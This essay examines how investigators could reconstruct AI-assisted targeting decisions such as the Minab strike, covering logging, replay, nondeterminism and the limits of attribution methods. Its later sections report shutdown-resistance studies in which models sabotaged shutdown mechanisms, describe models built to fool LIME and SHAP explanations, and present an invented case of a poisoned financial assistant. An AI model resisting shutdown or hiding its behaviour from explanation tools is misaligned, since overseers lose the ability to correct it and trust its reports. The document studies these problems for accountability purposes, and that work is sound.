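A Palantir spokesperson said that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor ..." and that no evidence points to a fault in its software. Two people familiar with the contracts agree that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but contractual duties do not establish what caused the strike. The claim about the software is hard to assess while the logs are secret. The new function does not disprove it, because companies also improve products that work, and American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence.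 If checking the data was never Maven's job, investigators should ask who let Central Command's staff believe that it was, and training materials might contain the answer.

Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, distinguishes between bad information and a bad system and counts Minab as a case of bad information. He argues that the system correctly processed a wrong entry and that anyone who consulted the same database would have reached the same conclusion. On this view, better software would have made no difference.

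Whether he is right depends on what else was in Maven. If the platform had only the database entry for this site, no processing could have corrected it. If it also had recent imagery showing a football pitch, the evidence against the label was already in the system, and better software might have alerted someone to it. The failure would then lie in both the data and the system. Investigators could settle the question with a list of everything Maven held on the site that morning. Santoro himself wants them to examine both the data and the system before they close a case.

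Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, blames the Pentagon as an institution. She argues that it used a deeply flawed process for selecting targets and had scrapped the policies and posts it created to prevent this kind of mistake. The lost posts might have allowed a longer check of each target. By a rough calculation, ten people with three 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets would have about 22 minutes for each, while one person would have about two. Twenty-two minutes is enough to find a school with an internet search, but the team would also have needed a place in the planning, which it did not have.

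The cuts cannot explain why the label was wrong in the first place. It stayed wrong after 2022, while the Pentagon was expanding its work on civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that its lists of protected sites were well known to be out of date when he worked there. Hegseth's cuts then stopped the centre's work on updating them. Investigators could test Crootof's view by checking how many other targets on the first day's list had wrong labels. One mislabelled site in 1,000 might be a rare slip, but dozens would point to the process she criticises.

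### What Maven did with the label

Investigators could trace how the wrong label stayed in the database without explaining how any AI model works. Planners using paper maps could have made the same mistake from the same entry. Satellite images show when the wall was built, and the analyst's remarks show that someone had noticed the changes by 2019. The history of the database entry, if the Pentagon kept one, would show who reviewed it and when. Interviews can establish why nobody connected the two systems and why no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site.

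It is unclear what Maven did between the moment planners loaded the entry and the commander's approval. It may only have displayed an old label on a new map. It may also have moved the site up the list, shown it with a high confidence score, or left out warnings from the source databases. Claude's tasks in Maven are disputed. Military Times adds drafting legal justifications for strikes to the list, but no public evidence shows that Claude processed anything about the school.

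If Maven only displayed the label, investigators should be able to establish that from its logs alone. If a trained model scored the site, they would also need the saved inputs and the same version of the model to find out what produced the score.

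## The records needed to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision

Saved inputs and the right model version help investigators only if they know that an AI system was used in the decision. After Minab, Central Command confirmed that AI had supported the campaign as a whole. An earlier death in Iraq shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI was used in a single strike.

### Whether anyone recorded the use of AI

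On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away, according to his family. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, later said in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes that night.

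Two years later, reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error that killed al-Rawi. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the military had investigated the strike and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

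The replies can both be true if the investigation never looked for AI. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, reports that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. It also interprets the second reply to mean that the military cannot tell whether AI contributed to any particular strike, but the quoted words concern only whether one death belongs to one set of strikes. Central Command may keep records of AI use that the spokesperson did not search. Even so, it could not connect a death it had accepted with strikes that its technology chief had described in public.

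The number of deaths is also unclear. According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the United States admitted two civilian deaths from that day in a December 2024 report but did not specify whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria. In a later review, the Pentagon admitted one. Al-Rawi's family received a condolence letter that did not mention how he died.

AI's part in a strike can also stay secret for years. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes a 2019 attack on a vehicle in Barisha, Syria, that killed two farm labourers and maimed a third. Maven detected the vehicle after people had missed it, and the ground commander called in the attack. The military rejected the survivor's claim, and the public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by Katrina Manson. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided remains classified, which suggests somebody could count them,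 though it is unclear from what records.

The then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, said in 2025 that the agency puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. An investigator can use the disclosure only if it stays attached when somebody copies the finding into a target file. Central Command has made no similar public commitment for strikes. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans decide what to attack is a policy for a whole campaign, and it does not establish whether anyone logs what AI contributed to each target.

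### What has to survive

Once investigators know that AI was involved, they need records from the moment of the decision. Each record usually contains information that the others lack.

| Record | What investigators cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and weights | Whether the model they are testing is the one that produced the output |
| System prompt, the standing instructions added to every request | Whether the fault lay in the instructions |
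| User prompt | Whether the question was ambiguous or suggested its own answer |
| Retrieved documents as they stood | Whether the model misread a sound source or repeated a false one |
| Tool calls, the model's requests to other software, with their results | Whether a search found nothing or failed to run |
| Sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks words | Whether the output was typical of the model or an unlucky draw |
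| What the operator saw | Whether a warning or a confidence score reached the person deciding |
| What the operator did, and when | Whether anyone opened the sources before approving |

In the case of the Chinese ship, the retrieved documents would matter most, because the finished report looks the same whether the chatbot repeated an error or invented one. If a secret intercept wrongly described the cargo as nuclear components, the chatbot repeated its error. If no document mentioned such components, the chatbot made them up.

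*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and databases. It sorts the evidence into three categories. The first is activity logs, which contain the timestamped inputs and outputs of every component. The second is system documentation and access, which covers the system's exact version, settings, change history and, for serious incidents, access to the model itself. The third is tool information, which covers what each tool could do, what state it was in and which errors it returned.

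These categories help because similar failures can have different origins. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, traced this to a change in the system prompt. Anyone who had only the users' questions and Grok's answers might have blamed the training data. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from looking up a customer's orders. A targeting system could fail in the same way if its search for nearby schools timed out and it treated the missing answer as "no schools". A log that stores only successful results would omit the timeout.

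Records don't always establish what caused an error. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company had full access to its own model and records, but it could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

The framework covers the agent in more detail than the person using it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds the organisational context, such as approval procedures, documented safeguards and changes made after the system entered use. For a strike, investigators would also need an image of the commander's screen, because the software's text output could include a warning that was hidden behind a tab. Similarly, the tapes from the USS Vincennes did not show what the captain did at his console.

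Some of the most useful records would show that a step was not taken. Investigators could use a log of every image-comparison request to establish whether anyone made one at Minab, provided they could trust the log to be complete.

### What disappears first

Some of these records will no longer exist if the investigator arrives late. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a process model for such investigations with four phases: collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the findings. Each phase differs depending on how much of the system the investigator can access.

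For collection, they adapt a rule from ordinary computer forensics, where investigators copy a machine's working memory before its disk because the memory vanishes when the power goes off. Their order of volatility for AI systems runs from the evidence that disappears fastest to the evidence that lasts longest:

1. The memory of the chips running the model, which holds its intermediate results
2. The assembled context window, meaning everything the model received for one answer
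3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The working memory of the host computer and of the software that coordinates the model
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The collection of documents the system searches
7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and its accumulated memory
8. The model's weights
9. The training data and the history of how developers made the model

The model's intermediate results may be overwritten within a single request, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their recovery "largely aspirational". An engineer who has the context window and the weights can recompute very similar results, so this loss is less serious than losing the context window. If nobody saved the context window and the documents have since changed, it cannot be recomputed, so it deserves priority when an armed force decides what to log.

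The organisation that used the system can save the short-lived evidence, but only if it switched on logging before anything went wrong. The durable evidence, such as weights and training data, is often more useful for tracing an error's origin, but it usually stays with the company that built the model.

Preserving evidence means being able to prove later that nobody altered it. For a fixed file such as the weights, investigators can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. A document collection that people update daily needs dated snapshots instead. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. With such a link, investigators would not need to rely on officials' conflicting memories of when Claude left Maven.

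### How access limits the conclusion

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their three levels of access with an invented case. A financial firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant can search documents, read clients' histories and carry out transactions that pass certain checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document, hidden instructions in a prompt, a model update or weak transaction checks.

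| Investigator | Access | What the investigator can use | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | White-box | Weights, training data and configuration | Poisoned training examples caused the steering; high confidence |
| Financial firm | Grey-box | Logs, prompts, documents and tool records, but no weights | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the checks ran as configured; medium confidence |
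| Regulator | Black-box | Outputs, reported version numbers and whatever others hand over | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but its source is unclear; low confidence |

The regulator is poorly placed to find the cause, partly because the provider has since updated the model. To study the old behaviour, the regulator has to build a substitute model that imitates it, and the substitute may behave the same way for different reasons. The firm is better placed because it can rule out some explanations by testing the parts it controls.

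The confidence levels are part of the invented story, and the scheme has not been tried on a body of real investigations. "High" may also be too generous a rating for the provider's finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for linking behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and should count as indicators, not proof. The provider also has a commercial interest in what it finds. Its finding would be more convincing if an outside expert could repeat the work on the provider's premises, as Ezell and colleagues recommend for severe incidents.

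If Palantir buys a language model from another company for Maven, the Pentagon is probably in the same position as the financial firm. The Pentagon can save prompts, documents and screens, but it needs the developer's help to examine the model. A family in Minab or Iraq has less than black-box access because it cannot see anything Maven produced. The regulator in the invented case can at least read the assistant's outputs.

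### Replaying the decision

Replay means running the same model version on the recorded inputs to reproduce an output. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) recommends re-creating an AI failure in a controlled setting from preserved data, configurations and models. For a language model, an engineer would restore the recorded version, check its hash, set the original sampling settings, and load the system prompt, user prompt and documents exactly as they were. Whenever the model calls a tool, she would supply the recorded result instead of querying the live database. She would then compare the new output with the saved one word by word to find the first difference.

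The saved tool results matter because databases change. Suppose officials corrected the entry for the Minab school the day after the strike. A replay that queried the live database would return "school", and a system that had recommended the site in February would appear to work correctly.

A provider may also replace a model without notice or send requests to different models under the same name. The engineer would then be testing the wrong system without knowing it, unless she could compare hashes.

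Even with everything else in place, a language model may give a different answer because the software picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before applying the softmax formula. At a temperature of 0.5, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, compared with 67, 24 and 9 at a temperature of 1. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, an engineer can try to repeat the random choices by reusing the seed, the number from which the software generates them. Some products withhold these controls. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5, for example, did not let users set the temperature.

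A model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove chance. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent one of Alibaba's Qwen models the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

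The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so if it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets zero. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The order of a long sum therefore affects the result slightly. Thinking Machines found that the order varies mainly because a server processes several users' requests together, and the software arranges its sums differently depending on how many there are, so an analyst's answer can depend on how busy the server was. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable moments.

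When the company's engineers rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The delay may be acceptable for a target list that people will study for an hour, but less so for air defence. The fix also has to be running when the incident happens, because an engineer who installs it afterwards will get the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the analyst got.

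Other measurements show that the effect varies by model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9 per cent with llama3.1-8b. Both models are small and older than those the Pentagon now uses, so the percentages may not apply to the newer ones. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a distinct output.

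Small numerical differences have the most effect when no token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they barely change a token's probability when it is close to 0 or 1 but have a considerable effect when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Logging the probabilities along with the words would therefore help an investigator see whether "nuclear" was almost certain in the report on the ship or only slightly more likely than "medical".

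Long conversations are harder to replay because each changed word becomes input for the words that follow. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found high unreliability even at temperature zero and attributed it to small differences that compound over tokens and turns. Investigators can limit this by giving the model the recorded conversation up to the disputed answer, so that only that answer can vary.

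An image classifier is easier to replay because it normally produces its scores in a single pass, without picking anything at random. Rounding may change a late decimal place in a score, but that affects the recommendation only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

### How likely the error was

A single replay that gives the right answer does not prove the original error came from somewhere else, because the engineer may have got a right answer by chance where the analyst got a wrong one. Repeated runs can measure how much the answers vary by chance.

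If an engineer replays the question about the Chinese ship 1,000 times and the chatbot reports nuclear components in 300 of the answers, the estimated probability of the error, p, is 30 per cent. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs. In this case the margin is about three percentage points. If none of the 1,000 answers contains the error, its probability is very likely below 0.3 per cent (roughly 3 divided by n).

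A handful of runs is unlikely to reproduce a rare error. If an error appears in a fraction p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The "New York City" version of Feynman's birthplace appeared in 0.8 per cent of answers, so ten runs would have had about an 8 per cent chance of producing it. An engineer would need 373 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

She also has to decide beforehand what counts as the error, because two texts can differ in every sentence and make the same false claim. In a milder example from *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 did the same task three times, and its success rate stayed close to 96 per cent although individual answers could differ.

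If a chatbot misidentifies the cargo in 30 per cent of runs, ordinary testing on similar questions should have revealed the weakness, and investigators can ask why it didn't. If it does so in one run in 1,000, testing would probably have missed the weakness, and the people checking the report were the only realistic defence. Either rate applies only to the recorded inputs and the restored model. To find out which input mattered, the engineer has to change the inputs and run the model again.

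### What logging costs

Storage is a weak reason not to keep text records. A request with 100,000 tokens of context takes up roughly half a megabyte, so 10,000 such requests a day would fill about five gigabytes. The weights of a model with 235 billion parameters take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but an archive needs only one copy per version. Drone video and satellite imagery are far larger, but a log can refer to the original file instead of copying it, as long as the archive never overwrites that file.

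It is harder to decide how long to keep the records. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange to have nothing stored. These were commercial terms from 2025, and military contracts may differ. But the United States admitted civilian deaths from the February 2024 strikes in a report published almost 11 months later, long after a 30-day limit would have erased the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer wherever incidents would be severe, even if nobody has reported one yet. That clearly includes targeting. It also includes border screening, but those logs would hold data on many innocent travellers, and removing their names would not fully protect them, because researchers have shown that such data can sometimes be traced back to individuals.

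Jamming or terrain may cut off a unit in the field for hours. Its devices can store records locally and send them later, but an explosion may destroy a device or the enemy may capture it before then. To reduce the loss, the unit can send the smallest items as soon as a link opens. These include the model version, the output, the operator's action and hashes of everything else. The devices' clocks also need to agree closely, because a 30-second difference may leave investigators unable to tell whether a warning arrived before or after the approval.

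Commanders may also worry that logging will interfere with the weapon, as American Patriot commanders did in 1991. A logging system can be built to drop records rather than interrupt the main system if something breaks, provided it marks where records are missing.

The most serious objection is that the log itself becomes a target. An enemy who obtained a complete record of AI-assisted targeting would learn which sources the Americans have, what their models overlook and how quickly their officers approve strikes. An insider might also want to change an embarrassing entry. Encryption and separate storage reduce the risk of exposure. To address tampering, an armed force can deposit hashes of the log with another institution, such as an inspector general's office, which could later detect a change without being able to read the log.

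Some questions can be answered without the full log. An entry in each strike file stating whether AI contributed to the targeting, and if so which system, would take a few bytes and reveal little to an enemy. With that entry, Central Command could have answered the question about al-Rawi's death.

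## Finding which inputs produced an output

A complete log contains everything a system received, but it does not show which parts led to the output. To find out, an engineer can change an input and run the system again, or use a feature attribution method, which assigns each input a share of the output. Attribution software is convenient and produces a tidy chart for almost any case. Researchers have found several ways these charts mislead, mostly because of how the methods calculate the shares.

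### How the methods work

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score S changes as the brightness xᵢ of one pixel changes. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "barracks" score by 0.002, the gradient for that pixel is 0.2. The software calculates the gradient for every pixel and colours the pixels where it is large. However, a pixel can matter and still have a gradient near zero, because a score close to its maximum hardly changes when any single pixel does. A variant called Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients at many steps between a blank image and the real one.

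Gradients require access to the model's weights. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, only requires running the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the output for each, and fits a simple formula g to the results by minimising

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is larger the more the copy resembles the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. If g is a weighted sum of the inputs, its weights are the explanation. LIME picks the copies at random, so a second run may give somewhat different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

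Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the system has only those inputs. If the inputs are added one at a time, φᵢ is the amount that input i adds to the score, averaged over all possible orders.

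In the building example, a stale database label, radio signals and imagery led a system to recommend a clinic as a target. These three inputs can be added in six orders. The label adds 0.50 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.45 when only the imagery precedes it, 0.60 when only the signals do, and 0.57 in the two orders where it comes last. Its share is the average over all six orders, 0.53. The same calculation gives 0.23 for the signals and 0.06 for the imagery, and the three shares add up to 0.82, the rise from 0.10 to 0.92. With three inputs, the engineer needs eight runs. With 20 she would need more than a million, so SHAP, a popular program for this purpose, estimates the shares from a sample of those runs.

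A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. The clinic case has two such explanations, because deleting either the label or the signals would have changed the result. Software that displays only one gives an accurate explanation but omits a cause. Counterfactual explanations are easy for a commander or a bereaved family to follow. They work less well for images, where the smallest change that flips a classifier's output can be a pattern of dots too faint for anyone to notice.

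### Shares and but-for causes

The label's share is more than twice the signals' share, though both are but-for causes of the recommendation. The imagery has a positive share even though it is not a but-for cause. The shares divide up the score, whereas the but-for test depended on whether the score reached 0.80. An engineer can also apply the Shapley formula to the recommendation itself, counting it as 1 if the system recommends the building and 0 if it doesn't.

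| | Label | Signals | Imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score, with a missing label left blank | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Share of the score, with "clinic" in place of a missing label | 0.745 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| Share of the recommendation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| But-for cause of the recommendation? | Yes | Yes | No |

Shapley values work better than the but-for test in the version of the example with two stale databases, where the but-for test misses both faulty entries. The Shapley formula also includes cases in which the other entry is missing, so each entry gets one sixth of the recommendation. The signals get the remaining two thirds even though the radio recordings were accurate, so a large share is not a sign of error, let alone of fault.

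The second row of the table also assumes that the correct label, "clinic", would hold the score at 0.02 whatever else the system received. The label's share then rises to 0.745 because the wrong label is being compared with the correct one instead of a blank. Both figures are right. The comparison with a blank shows how much the system relied on having any label at all, and the comparison with the correct label shows how much difference the mistake made, which is usually what investigators want to know.

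Standard software often makes this choice without the user noticing. SHAP typically replaces a removed input with values from a sample of other cases. In a targeting database, most of those cases might be barracks too, so "removing" the label would usually put the same label back, and its share would shrink towards zero. An expert report that gives Shapley values without specifying the replacement is incomplete.

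### How the methods have performed in tests

An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

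When the researchers randomised the network's weights, plain gradient maps changed considerably, as did those from GradCAM, a method that highlights broader regions. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps as before. In the Integrated Gradients maps, a person could still make out a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, produced similar pictures. An analyst who sees the outline of a truck highlighted may therefore be looking at a property of the photograph rather than of the classifier.

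*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the images and the task. In tasks designed with several objects in each picture, Guided Backpropagation passed too. A laboratory result therefore doesn't settle whether a method suits a particular case, and investigators would do better to repeat the check on the model and imagery in question. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) shows how to adapt the two tests to detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them.

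Different methods also give different answers about the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen this happen. They then compared six methods on four datasets. When they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest for a news-article classifier, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the words at the same rank. For images, LIME and SHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

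Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient measures the effect of slightly changing an input, while a Shapley value measures the effect of removing it, and these effects can differ for the same model. But users rarely choose a method based on what it measures. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people had encountered such disagreements at work. Half of them followed personal rules of thumb, such as preferring a favourite or a recent method, and five had no way to resolve the disagreement. Two opposing experts could each pick the chart that suits their client and defend it as standard practice.

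A supplier can also build a model that deceives the software. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detected the altered inputs and switched to a harmless rule for them. One model used only race to predict whether real defendants in Florida would reoffend. When the harmless rule used a single irrelevant feature, LIME ranked that feature first instead of race for every defendant in the test. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still did not rank race first in 84 per cent of cases. However, the model built to fool SHAP matched the original racist model's predictions for only 91 per cent of real defendants.

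A defence contractor would take a great risk by doing this deliberately, but unrealistic inputs can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. A classifier that has never seen a compound with a grey square over its gate may react to the square. Engineers can reduce both problems by changing inputs realistically, for example by swapping in another image of the same place. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack by Slack and colleagues.

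### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over a set of comparison cases (the baseline). It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get by itself.

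Suppose two models score a building using only the age of its database entry. Both give 0.60 for a three-year-old entry and average 0.40 over the baseline, so a complete method must assign the age a share of 0.20 in both. But around three years, the score might rise with age in one model and fall in the other. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the share whether a slightly newer entry would have made a recommendation more or less likely.

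The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any complete and linear method, and any test that uses only its shares to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting one that is absent. Both are taken in the worst case over all the models considered. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the shares are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

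The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around its actual value and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. The second is that the models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the actual input with straight-line behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks are usually this flexible, but linear models aren't, and attribution works well on linear models.

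A worst-case theorem doesn't show how well the methods work on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on eight datasets. On almost every dataset, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying inputs that the model was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the researchers treated each pixel as an input, and a method that scores whole regions might do better.

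Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model enough times to answer it. They calculate that n random tests detect a model's sensitivity to one input with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. Here ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is the range over which the input varies, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give at least a 92 per cent chance of detection. Testing ten inputs that may act together takes roughly 20,000 runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but requires a lot of computation for a large language model.

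The theorem matters little in the clinic case because the engineer doesn't need the shares. She can run all eight combinations and read the answer from the results.

### Attempted repairs

Most of these experiments used models that are small by today's standards, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones, but the theorem does, because larger networks are more flexible. Some researchers have looked for ways around these problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attribution can fail even on very simple functions if their inputs are correlated, and proposes giving shares to groups of inputs instead. In the clinic case, that might mean treating the label and the signals as a pair. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This makes reports more consistent, though the methods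 can still agree on a wrong explanation.

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, write that explanations of object detectors still depend heavily on the type of model, its training data and where it operates, and that explanations often get worse when new data differ from the training data. Both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, and they present this as a practitioners' judgment, without measurements. If they are right, explanations are least reliable in unfamiliar settings, where classifiers also tend to fail.

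### Changing the evidence and running the model again

An engineer can remove or rewrite the documents, instructions and questions given to a language model one at a time. After restoring the recorded model and its settings, she can run the original case many times, change one input, run it many times again, and compare how often the error appears.

In the earlier example, the chatbot reports nuclear components on the Chinese ship in 30 per cent of 1,000 runs. Without one particular intercept, it does so in 2 per cent of another 1,000. The drop is 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three. If the intercept never prevented an error, it caused about 28 of every 30 errors, or 93 per cent. This is strong evidence that the intercept caused the error in the analyst's answer, though some doubt remains because the chatbot can also make the error without it.

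Removing a document also shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it, which can itself affect the answer. As a control, the engineer can replace the document with an unrelated intercept of similar length. She can also test whether the analyst's question was leading by replacing "Which weapons components are on board?" with "What is on board?" If two documents make the same false claim, removing only one may change little, so she has to remove both. Ten documents can be kept or removed in 1,024 combinations, and testing each 1,000 times would take more than a million runs, so it makes sense to start with the documents that mention the disputed claim.

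Researchers have used this method to test a claim about an AI system's motives. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. In 2025, a team at the AI company Google DeepMind looked for a simpler explanation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and suspected that the instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority.

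The researchers then stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority. Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. When the researchers instead removed the conflict by asking for a shutdown only after the task was finished, the models complied every time. The unclear priority was therefore a but-for cause of the sabotage in these tests.

The ambiguous instructions may not have been the only cause. The team did not rule out self-preservation, and one reader commenting on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that a clear instruction might outweigh a tendency to avoid shutdown. Similarly, in the clinic case, removing the signals blocks the recommendation but does not make the stale label harmless.

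In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade reported that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not always end it. Its larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

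An investigator should therefore try several wordings and positions before drawing general conclusions about a model's behaviour. For a single incident, the wording actually used matters most. If a targeting assistant failed to follow a standing instruction to flag old intelligence, moving that instruction into the analyst's question would show whether its position caused the failure.

### Models that people can read directly

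The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explaining a black-box model afterwards. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026), she considered such explanations unstable, often unfaithful to the model, and no basis for formal accountability. She recommended models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds points for each factor. With a scorecard, an investigator could see how many points the stale label contributed.

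Simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones on tables of figures, contrary to the usual objection to them. Krishna and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, matched a neural network at predicting risk scores for defendants (both were right 84 per cent of the time) and beat it at predicting credit risk, by 74 per cent to 70. Border agencies that score travellers from a few dozen recorded facts should have to show that they need a more complicated model.

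Images and free text are harder. A single pixel has no meaning, and nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises a missile launcher from above in any weather. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a partial answer, an image classifier designed to map how much each patch of an image contributes to its output. The maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, as they should. But such a map only shows where the evidence was, and people still can't tell from it how the classifier interpreted that evidence. For text, Leonelli replies to Rudin that no one can replace a large language model with a decision tree.

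Leonelli suggests using a language model to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network to draw the conclusion. The Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities that experts have approved. In a targeting system, one model might estimate whether an image shows military trucks, and a published formula would combine that estimate with the age of the database entry and the signals. People could inspect and challenge the formula, but they would still have to trust the first step. Leonelli admits that turning language into fixed variables is an unsolved problem. His proposal is conceptual, and he illustrates it with a scenario about welfare benefits instead of testing a working system.

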